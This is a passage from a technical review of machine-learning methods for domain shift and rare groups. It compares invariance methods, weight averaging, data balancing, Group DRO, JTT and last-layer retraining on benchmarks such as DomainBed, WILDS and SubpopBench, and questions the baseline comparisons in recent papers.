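Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), look for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Suppose the core cue agrees with the label 85% of the time in every domain, while a shortcut agrees 95% of the time in one training domain and 90% in another. ERM relies on the shortcut. But a classifier that uses only the shortcut should be 95% confident in one domain and 90% in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. A classifier that uses only the core cue should be 85% confident in both, so IRM favors the core cue.

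Let $\Phi$ be the part of the network that computes features, $w$ the classifier on top, and $R_e$ the risk in training domain $e$. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

Each constraint contains its own optimisation problem, which makes this very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies it:

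$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

The gradient shows whether scaling all predictions up or down would lower the risk in domain $e$. If the model is too confident in one domain, shrinking its predictions would lower its risk there, so the penalty is positive.

CORAL compares the features directly. If $\mu_d$ and $C_d$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the features in domain $d$, it adds a penalty of the form

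$$\lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'} \rVert_F^2$$

for each pair of training domains, where the second term sums the squared differences between the matrix entries.

DANN trains a second classifier $h$ to name the domain from the features $g(x)$, while training the features to make that impossible:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\, \max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x)), y) - \lambda\, \ell(h(g(x)), d)\big].$$

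CORAL and DANN can both discard useful information if the domains contain different mixes of labels. Suppose half of one hospital's slides contain tumours and only a tenth of another's do. A feature that detects tumours perfectly then averages 0.5 in one hospital and 0.1 in the other, and the penalty pushes the network to reduce this difference. C-DANN, a variant of DANN, avoids the problem by matching features separately within each label. IRM also avoids it, because it compares how features relate to labels and lets feature frequencies vary between domains.

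### When does IRM keep the shortcut?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a model with two sets of features. Given a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the core features are normally distributed around $y\mu_c$ in every domain. The $d_e$ environmental features are distributed around $y\mu_e$ with variance $\sigma_e^2$, and both $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the domain. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ training domains and sees an invertible mixture of all the features.

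If the mixture is linear, the best solution to IRM's original problem ignores the environmental features if and only if $E > d_e$, apart from some degenerate cases. With fewer domains, some combination of environmental features can look invariant. Suppose waterbird photos are on average 3 units brighter and 1 unit bluer than neutral in one domain, and 1 unit brighter and 3 units bluer in another, with landbird photos shifted equally far the other way. If the noise is equal in both domains, the sum of brightness and blueness has the same relation to the label in each. IRM will use this sum because it lowers the training risk, but the relation could reverse in a third domain.

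For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features near the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so it looks like an excellent solution. On a domain far enough from the training domains, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly all inputs, and if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, nearly all of those predictions are wrong. The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and gradient descent on a real network may not find it.

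The practical penalty has a separate weakness, which more domains can't fix. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show this with two cues, $x_1$ (core) and $x_2$ (shortcut), each +1 or −1. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for their correlations with the label, so that a cue that is right 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8. For a predictor $f = ax_1 + bx_2$ with squared loss, the penalty is zero in a domain when

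$$a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\,c_1c_2 = a\,c_1 + b\,c_2.$$

The intended solution, $b = 0$ and $a = c_1$, satisfies this in every domain. But a solution that uses the shortcut, $a = 1/(2c_1)$ and $b^2 = 1/2 - 1/(4c_1^2)$, also satisfies it for every value of $c_2$. This second solution exists whenever $c_1^2 > 1/2$, that is, when the core cue is right more than about 85.4% of the time.

In their example, the core cue is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. In the test domain the shortcut is right only 10% of the time. The losses are:

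| Method | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with an unrestricted classifier | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier, as in IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors still assign the label that the core cue indicates, so their accuracy is 90% in every domain. The practical version does worse than ERM only because its confidence depends more on the shortcut. This false solution doesn't exist in Coloured MNIST, on which Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM, because the core cue there is right 75% of the time.

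Both analyses assume unlimited data. With limited data, an invariant feature can look slightly different in each domain by chance. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found that IRMv1 fails to approximate IRM when each domain supplies too few examples, even with enough domains. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose requiring the average prediction for each label to be the same across domains. They report much better results than IRMv1 on synthetic image problems, but their guarantee covers linear problems and again requires enough domains.

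Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for the linear case that requires more than $d - r + d/r$ suitably varied domains, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the learned features, but they called it pessimistic. In their simulations with 20 inputs and three training domains, IRM estimated the true weights far more accurately than ERM in most cases.

### What did DomainBed find?

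Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods, using the same networks, augmentation and tuning for each, on seven datasets, including four not described above. VLCS combines four older photo collections that share five classes, TerraIncognita contains wildlife photos from four camera locations, and DomainNet contains images of objects in six styles. In Rotated MNIST, each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle.

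These are the average accuracies on unseen domains, in per cent, when validation data from the training domains decide which model to keep:

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 97.9 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
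| Group DRO | 52.0 | 98.1 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |
| mixup | 51.9 | 98.1 | 77.7 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| MLDG | 51.6 | 98.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.2 | 46.1 | 41.8 | 66.8 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 98.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 98.1 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 97.9 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| C-DANN | 51.9 | 98.0 | 78.2 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |

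(Group DRO treats each domain as a group, and mixup blends images from different domains. MLDG adjusts the network on some training domains so that it also improves on others. MMD matches feature distributions using a more general measure than CORAL's.)

CORAL leads ERM by 0.2 points and mixup leads it by 0.1. Under the other two selection rules, MMD has the highest average. It beats ERM by 0.9 points with leave-one-domain-out validation and by 0.5 points with test-domain validation. The 0.9-point lead comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, without which MMD averages slightly below ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method improves on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules.

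They don't claim that improvement is impossible. They question whether some of the tests are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could collect and label a few.

### Do real-world domains give a different answer?

*WILDS* uses shifts from real applications, and its 2021 baseline results are no kinder to the alternatives. The table gives in-distribution scores for ERM and scores on the shifted test data for four methods, rounded to whole numbers:

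| Dataset | Metric | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93 | 70 | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47 | 31 | 33 | 15 | 24 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | Accuracy in the worst region | 49 | 32 | 32 | 30 | 31 |

(For fMoW, the in-distribution score comes from a model that also trained on images from the test years.)

ERM loses between 16 and 23 points under these shifts, and only CORAL recovers any of this loss, gaining about 2 points on iWildCam. The Camelyon17 scores vary by 6 to 8 points between runs, so the order of the methods there means little, but all of them score well below the 90.5% that Gao and colleagues reached on the unseen hospital by varying stain colours. Zhu and colleagues also list *WILDS* among the benchmarks on which ERM has been hard to beat.

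### Do the averages hide real gains?

One objection to DomainBed's main result is that it averages over some datasets on which no method could do much better than the others. On the two digit datasets, the nine methods score within half a point of each other. A method that gained 1.4 points on each of the other five datasets but nothing on these two would gain only 1.0 point on the overall average.

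On single datasets, some leads are larger. DANN beats ERM by 1.3 points on VLCS, mixup by 1.5 on OfficeHome and MMD by 2.1 on TerraIncognita. With nine methods and seven datasets, some such leads will occur by chance, so it is useful to see which of them recur. The 2021 edition of DomainBed has slightly different scores, which Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, quote for four datasets. The table shows each method's lead over ERM in points, with the 2020 edition first:

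| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | +0.3, +0.7 | +0.3, +1.3 | +1.1, +2.2 | −0.8, +1.5 |
| mixup | −1.4, −0.9 | +0.3, −0.1 | +1.5, +1.6 | +1.7, +1.8 |
| DANN | −1.1, −1.8 | +1.3, +1.1 | −2.1, −0.6 | +1.2, +0.6 |
| IRM | −1.3, −2.0 | +0.7, +1.0 | −0.9, −2.2 | +0.7, +1.5 |
| MMD | −0.7, −0.9 | −0.7, 0.0 | +0.2, −0.2 | +2.1, −3.9 |

MMD went from leading ERM on TerraIncognita to trailing it by almost 4 points. Mixup's pattern of gains on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita and losses on PACS barely changed, so the objection has some merit. Averaged over the four datasets, CORAL's lead grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points, partly because ERM scored lower in the later edition. CORAL is the most promising of these methods, but its advantage is small and it did poorly on Camelyon17.

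### Do invariance methods need more domains?

Another defence of invariance methods is that the benchmarks have too few domains for them to work. On PACS, a model trains on three styles, and styles surely differ in more than two ways, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition $E > d_e$ almost certainly fails.

But IRM did poorly on iWildCam even with more domains. It trained on images from 243 cameras and scored 15, less than half of ERM's score. Each camera may have supplied too few images of each species, in line with the sampling problem that *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* describes. Or a forest may have far more than 243 incidental features. In either case, a developer would have to collect much more data before IRM's guarantees applied.

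Most image benchmarks lack posterior drift, as Zhu and colleagues emphasise, and this may also help ERM perform as well as these methods regardless of the number of domains.

### Weight averaging does help

The most consistent gains under DomainBed's protocol come from methods that don't look for invariant features at all. They average the weights of several networks,

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m,$$

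and use the result as a single network, so a prediction costs no more than before. This works when the networks are close relatives, for example snapshots from one training run or runs that start from the same pretrained weights.

*SWAD* (2021) builds on stochastic weight averaging, which first trains a network as usual. It then continues training with a learning rate that is high or repeatedly rises and falls, and averages snapshots of the weights taken every few epochs (passes through the data). The average tends to lie in a flatter minimum than the one ERM finds. SWAD takes snapshots much more often and uses validation data to decide when to start and stop averaging.

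*Ensemble of Averages* (2021) lists SWAD's published scores next to two sets of scores for ERM, one from DomainBed and one from new runs:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, from DomainBed | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| ERM, new runs | 84.4 | 77.1 | 66.6 | 48.3 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

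SWAD beats both versions of ERM on all five datasets, by about 3 points on average. None of the methods in DomainBed's original comparison did this. With a stronger pretrained network, the lead is 5.2 points (73.2% against 68.0%).

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) introduced DiWA, which averages the weights of networks from separate training runs. DiWA averages all 20 networks from DomainBed's search, or a subset chosen with validation data, instead of keeping only the best one, so it requires no more training than DomainBed's ERM. A larger version averages 60 networks from three different splits of the data, but the paper reports no standard deviations for it because repeating it would take too much computation.

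SWAD and DiWA still minimise the average loss on the pooled data, and the weight averaging itself uses no domain labels. Their success is therefore better evidence for improving ERM than for replacing it. Consistent with this, Teterwak and colleagues found that these methods add less than half a point to ERM++, which already averages weights.

### How strong are the results from 2026?

Yeom and colleagues report one of the highest recent averages with DomainBed's usual ResNet-50. Their method, RC-Align, repeatedly holds out one training domain, adapts the network to the others, and then updates the original weights so that the adapted network does well on the held-out domain. During adaptation, a penalty pulls each image's features towards the average features of the same class in other domains. The method also applies a form of mixup inside the network by blending the features of different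 images.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 70.3 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| RC-Align | 87.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 73.0 |

Yeom and colleagues' method leads ERM by 4.1 points, well beyond DomainBed's one-point limit, and needs only 1.45 times as much training time. But it leads SWAD by 1.0 point, and the comparison leaves out ERM++. They also ran only their own method and took the baseline scores from earlier papers. Even in their test of the method's components on VLCS, the ERM and MLDG scores are identical to the copied ones.

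Their theory doesn't settle the matter either. It bounds the distance between feature distributions by the alignment penalty plus two other terms, one of which is the diameter of the feature space. Since no two distributions in that space can be further apart than its diameter, the bound holds even if the penalty has no effect.

Authors commonly copy baseline results from earlier papers and often disclose it. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) takes all its PACS baselines from DomainBed's 2021 edition and adds new runs only for its own method. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) marks some baselines as reproduced and cites earlier papers for others, including SWAD.

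Copying published baseline scores saves a lot of computation, but the same baseline can score quite differently when someone else runs it. ERM's average on PACS is 85.7% in DomainBed's 2020 edition, 84.4% in *Ensemble of Averages* and 83.8% in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. CORAL scores 46.4% on TerraIncognita in DomainBed's 2020 edition but 41.6% when reproduced in *Common Principal Component Networks*. On DomainNet, SWAD leads ERM by 5.3 points with the copied baseline and 2.9 with the rerun one. Training length may explain part of that difference. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, uses 15,000 training steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on the other datasets, so a copied score from a shorter run would put ERM at a disadvantage. With discrepancies this large, RC-Align's one-point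 lead over SWAD could easily disappear if one team ran both methods.

Fine-tuning can also remove a method's lead over baselines. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome over recent baselines, apparently without fine-tuning the pretrained ResNet18. When every method fine-tuned the whole network, with PACS photos as the unseen domain, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The paper attributes this to photos resembling the ImageNet pretraining data so closely that the training objective hardly matters. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether the gains on drawings and paintings would remain if every method fine-tuned the whole network.

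## What helps groups that are rare in the training data?

Rare groups should be easier to help than unseen domains, because the training set contains at least a few examples from them, and a developer can make those examples count for more.

### Balancing the data

The simplest approach is to make every group count equally. With $n$ training examples in $m$ groups, and $n_g$ of them in group $g$, reweighting multiplies the loss of each example in the group by

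$$w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}.$$

In the Waterbirds dataset, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land gets a weight of 21.4 and each of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land gets 0.34, so an image from the rare group counts about 62 times as much as one from the common group.

Resampling draws images from each group equally often and does not change the loss. The gradient is the same on average as with reweighting, but the batches are different. With reweighting and batches of 108 images, 28% of batches contain no waterbird on land, and the few that appear in the other batches have very large weights. With resampling, a batch contains about 27 of them, all drawn from the same 56 photographs. Over 5,000 training steps, each photograph appears about 2,400 times, compared with 113 times in ordinary training, so the network may memorise them.

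Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, less than 5%. This stops the network from relying on the majority, but it also removes most of the variety in the training set.

A developer without group labels can still balance the classes. On Waterbirds, this raises the waterbirds' share of the total weight from 23% to 50%. However, 95% of them are on water, so the class remains correlated with the background.

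Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) argued for these simple methods in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, where they found that balancing does about as well as more elaborate methods. Balancing is also easier to tune, since the group sizes determine the weights.

### Group DRO

Equal weights aren't necessarily the right ones, because a rare group may be easy and a common one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues (2019), adjusts the weights during training. It starts with equal weights $q_g$ and repeats these steps:

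1. Compute the current loss $L_g$ of each group on a batch.
2. Multiply each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network by a gradient step on $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

Suppose four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.2, and $\eta = 0.01$. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the weight of the group with loss 2.0 would rise from 25% to 65%. In practice its loss should fall as its weight grows, and the weights then change more slowly.

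Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher training loss, so it only works while the groups' losses differ. A large network can memorise every training image, which brings all the losses close to zero, and changing the group weights then has almost no effect. The rare group can still have a high error on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine Group DRO with strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the network's parameters or early stopping.

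### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, uses a model's mistakes instead. It first trains a model by ERM for a limited time and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model by ERM, multiplying the loss on those examples by a factor $\lambda$.

If the first model relied only on the background, its mistakes on Waterbirds would be the 184 landbirds over water and the 56 waterbirds on land. If each mistake were then given a weight of $\lambda = 19$, waterbirds would make up 23% of the total weight on each background, so the background would no longer predict the label.

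Real models make other mistakes too. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how many of the misclassified examples come from rare groups. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples whose attribute matches the label, and suppose the first model predicts the label suggested by the attribute with probability $1-\epsilon$. The rare groups' share of the mistakes is

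$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, rare groups account for 72% of the first model's mistakes when $\epsilon = 0.02$, but only 32% when $\epsilon = 0.1$. Wrong labels are a problem for JTT, as they are for UMIX. If the first model followed the background perfectly but a random 10% of the labels were wrong, rare groups would again account for only 32% of the apparent mistakes, and JTT would mostly upweight mislabelled images.

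### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the assumption that a network trained by ERM has already learned useful features but combines them badly. DFR freezes all of the trained network except the last layer, then fits a new last layer on group-balanced data, usually taken from the validation set. In a ResNet-50 with two classes, the last layer has only about 4,100 of the 23.5 million parameters, so a small balanced set may be enough.

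The two-cue example shows why this can work. Suppose the network's features include both cues, each +1 or −1. The best linear score on the training data is

$$1.73 \times \text{core} + 2.94 \times \text{shortcut},$$

where the weights are $\log(0.85/0.15)$ and $\log(0.95/0.05)$. Whenever the cues disagree, the prediction follows the shortcut. On balanced data the shortcut is right only half of the time, so the refitted score is $1.73 \times \text{core}$. Accuracy on examples where the shortcut is wrong rises from 0% to 85%, with the same features as before.

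If the original training had produced a network that never computed the core cue, no new last layer could recover it.

### How do the methods compare?

In their benchmark, SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 image, text and clinical datasets. For their main results, they assumed that the groups were unlabelled, even in the validation data. They therefore treated each class as a group in methods that need groups, and selected models by worst-class accuracy.

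The left-hand column below gives the published averages, in per cent. These aren't all worst-group accuracies, because the summary scores for three datasets differ from the detailed results. On the chest X-ray dataset CXRMultisite, for example, ERM scores 50.1% in the summary but has a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% in the detailed results. The other columns are averages over the remaining nine datasets.

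| Method | No group labels, 12 datasets | No group labels, 9 datasets | Group labels, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9 | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| mixup | 60.0 | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| LISA | 60.0 | 62.0 | 74.6 |
| JTT | 60.1 | 61.2 | 67.6 |
| Reweighting | 63.6 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| Resampling | 64.3 | 67.0 | 73.8 |
| Group DRO | 64.5 | 66.6 | 73.9 |
| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 66.1 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| DFR | 66.2 | 69.7 | 72.0 |

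(CRT also refits only the last layer, but on balanced samples of the training set.)

With group labels, LISA scores almost 10 points higher than mixup. Without group labels, its scores match mixup's, probably because LISA needs the attributes to choose which examples to pair, and without them it can only pair examples at random, as mixup does.

The gains also vary widely across datasets, which the averages don't show. Without group labels, DFR beats ERM by 34.1 points on CheXpert, 19.9 on Waterbirds and 16.1 on CelebA. On the other six of the nine datasets, it is within 3 points of ERM, and below it on four.

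DFR scores 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels, which seems too high for a method that balances only the classes. CRT, which does much the same thing, scores 76.3%. DFR probably does better because it refits the last layer on the validation set, where Sagawa and colleagues had already split each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Balancing the classes therefore also balanced the groups. A developer whose validation data resemble the training data wouldn't get this benefit.

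The results with group labels support Idrissi and colleagues. Plain reweighting has the highest average in the table, one point above Group DRO. However, Yang and colleagues chose the models in this setting by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. Even the average for ERM, which does not use group labels in training, rises by 2.4 points. The 7 to 9 point increases for Group DRO and reweighting are too large to come from model selection alone, unless these methods benefit from it much more than ERM does.

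JTT did much worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than in the results that other papers quote. Garg and colleagues list published worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while Yang and colleagues obtained 72.0% and 70.0%, even with selection on the test set. Their CelebA result varied by about 10 points between runs. JTT depends on stopping the first model at the right moment, so it may need more careful tuning than a search over 16 settings provides.

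No method worked well on CXRMultisite. For this dataset, Yang and colleagues combined X-rays from two medical centres so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from one centre and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Pneumonia is also so rare in the combined data that ERM reaches 98.3% average accuracy by never predicting it. With group labels, the best method reached a worst-group accuracy of 27.8%, with a spread of 11.4 points between runs.

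### Is the problem in the features or the classifier?

To find out where ERM goes wrong, Yang and colleagues split each network into its last layer, which they call the classifier, and everything before it, which computes the features. They trained each part either normally or on balanced data. The changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points, were:

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
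|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, ERM usually learns the features needed for the rare groups but gives them too little weight in the last layer. Retraining that layer on balanced data can correct this with little computation. Balancing doesn't help under attribute generalisation, because it can't supply examples of an attribute value that is absent from the training data.

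Yang and colleagues conclude from the result for attribute imbalance that ERM's features are good enough only for certain shifts. This may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without group labels, they could balance only the classes, which doesn't help when an attribute value is equally rare in every class. In the MultiNLI dataset, for example, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether a sentence contains a negation. The three classes are already almost equal in size, so balancing them changes almost nothing.

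In the results with group labels, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66.8% for ERM, 70.7% for CRT and 76.0% for Group DRO. On MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset with attribute imbalance, the scores were 68.9%, 71.0% and 74.4%, in the same order. Correcting the last layer, as CRT does, therefore helps under attribute imbalance if the groups are known, but training the whole network for the worst group, as Group DRO does, helps more. This fits the view that the features also need improving, and it shows that methods can help more with attribute imbalance than the 0.0 suggests.

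If the features are at fault, one can add a term to the loss that acts on them directly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, first compute the average features of each group. The difference between two groups with the same label gives a spurious direction, and the difference between two groups with the same attribute gives a core direction. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the classifier relies on the spurious and core directions, taking into account how far apart the groups lie. Their analysis gives a worst-group error of

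$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)$$

in the usual case, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the error is 16%. Reducing $a$ to zero lowers it to 7%. Their method, SCER, therefore adds a penalty on $a$ and a reward for $b$ to the worst-group loss.

SCER achieved worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 86.7% on MetaShift. Park and colleagues took many of the baseline scores from earlier papers and left DFR out of their main comparison on image datasets. In SubpopBench, DFR with group labels scored 91.0%, 90.4% and 85.4% on the same datasets. SCER's leads of 0.2 to 1.3 points are small for a comparison between separate studies.

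### Better worst-group accuracy can mean worse precision

A model can gain worst-group accuracy while losing precision, which is the share of its predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the precision of the worst class.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show no disease. One model correctly labels 50 of these as clear and wrongly labels 54 of the other 900 as clear. Its accuracy on clear X-rays is 50%, and its precision, the share of X-rays labelled clear that really are clear, is 48%. Another model correctly labels 80 of the clear X-rays but wrongly labels 180 others as clear, so its accuracy on clear X-rays is 80% and its precision is 31%. The second model has better worst-class accuracy, but most people would be more worried by its 180 missed cases of disease than by the first model's 54.

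The results with group labels show the same pattern on two datasets but not on a third:

| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-class precision | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | ERM | 50.2 | 37.6 | 86.9 | 84.8 |
| CheXpert | DFR | 71.7 | 27.6 | 78.2 | 85.5 |
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6 | 76.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| CelebA | DFR | 90.4 | 63.2 | 91.9 | 97.9 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1 | 60.7 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
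| Waterbirds | DFR | 91.0 | 77.5 | 92.3 | 97.4 |

On CheXpert and CelebA, DFR hardly changes the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a random example of one class higher for that class than a random example of the other. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold at which a score becomes a prediction, so this result means that DFR doesn't separate the classes any better overall. It mostly predicts the rare class more often, which finds more of its members but also produces more false alarms. A developer might get much of the same gain by lowering the ERM model's threshold.

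On Waterbirds, AUROC rises by 6.4 points, and precision and worst-group accuracy both rise. The trade-off between these last two measures, which Yang and colleagues call fundamental, seems to apply mainly when a method shifts the balance between classes without making them easier to tell apart. Both measures can improve when a method removes a strong shortcut.

The predicted probabilities can also become less reliable. On CheXpert, DFR raised the calibration error from 8.6 to 39.5 points. A doctor who relied on those probabilities would be badly misled unless someone recalibrated the model.

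### Methods that infer the groups

Several methods from 2026 build on JTT's idea that hard examples reveal the rare groups. Garg and colleagues use this idea to build a neural classification tree. After a round of training, the method splits each class into an "easy" branch for the training images the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it misclassified. It then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class, and can repeat the split. For a new image, the predicted branch gives the developer a guess about what kind of example it is, which JTT and DFR don't provide.

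The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds over water in Waterbirds and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. The method therefore finds most members of the rare groups, but these figures don't measure how many other images end up in the same branches. Garg and colleagues claim only that the worst-group accuracy matches or approaches that of the best methods, which would still be useful for a method that uses no group labels.

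Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, use a softer measure of difficulty. For each class, they average the features of its training images to get a prototype. An image's margin is its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to that of the other class. The method then works as follows:

1. Train briefly by ERM, and split the training images at the median margin into two halves.
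2. Treat the halves as two domains, and continue training with the IRM penalty.
3. Save several checkpoints along the way, and fit a new group-balanced last layer to each.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy after this refitting.

Splitting at the median margin isolates rare groups poorly. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images conflict with the background shortcut, so even a perfect ranking would give a low-margin half in which 10% of the images conflict. The other half would contain none, however, and IRM requires only that the shortcut work better in one half than in the other.

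The last step may be more widely useful than the inferred groups. A checkpoint can have the best features but poor worst-group accuracy because of its last layer. If a developer plans to refit that layer, it makes sense to compare checkpoints after refitting.

Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% for ProME, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that uses the same group labels. They took the baseline scores from published papers with different protocols, which may account for some of the 3.1-point difference. ProME doesn't need group labels for the training data, but it still needs them for the validation set, so it can't help with a group that nobody has thought of.

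### When the rare group itself changes

Balancing and Group DRO both rely on the mix of examples within each group staying the same between training and testing, which is hardest to guarantee for the rarest group. If most of the 56 waterbirds on land were gulls, a model could do well on them and fail on ducks, and giving the gulls more weight wouldn't help.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that existing robust methods consistently fail when the minority groups change between training and testing. In some tests, they only divided the existing images differently between the training and test sets, without adding noise or outside images.

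Their remedy extends Group DRO by letting each group's distribution $P_g$ move to a nearby distribution $Q_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \max_{Q_g:\,W_\infty(Q_g, P_g)\le \epsilon_g} \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

The distance $W_\infty$ limits how far any single image may move in the space of features just before the last layer, and the label must stay the same. The model therefore has to classify each image correctly even after the worst change to its features that the limit allows. This resembles the adversarial augmentation of Volpi and colleagues, but the limit depends on the size of the group. On Waterbirds, the limit for waterbirds on land would be 7.9 times that for landbirds on land, because a smaller sample represents its group less reliably.

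Jo and colleagues report strong results for this method on their new tests and on standard benchmarks. Since they designed the new tests around the failure their method addresses, other researchers' tests would be more convincing. The developer also has to choose $\epsilon$ without knowing how much the group will change. A small move in feature space may turn a gull into a slightly different gull, but probably not into a duck.

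## Do the findings hold for text, tables and other data?

A cropped photograph of a gull usually still shows a gull, but few changes to a sentence or a table row preserve the correct label as reliably. For example, deleting "not" from "not worth watching" reverses the opinion. Methods that perturb training examples may therefore work less well on other kinds of data than on images.

### What can a developer alter in a sentence or a table?

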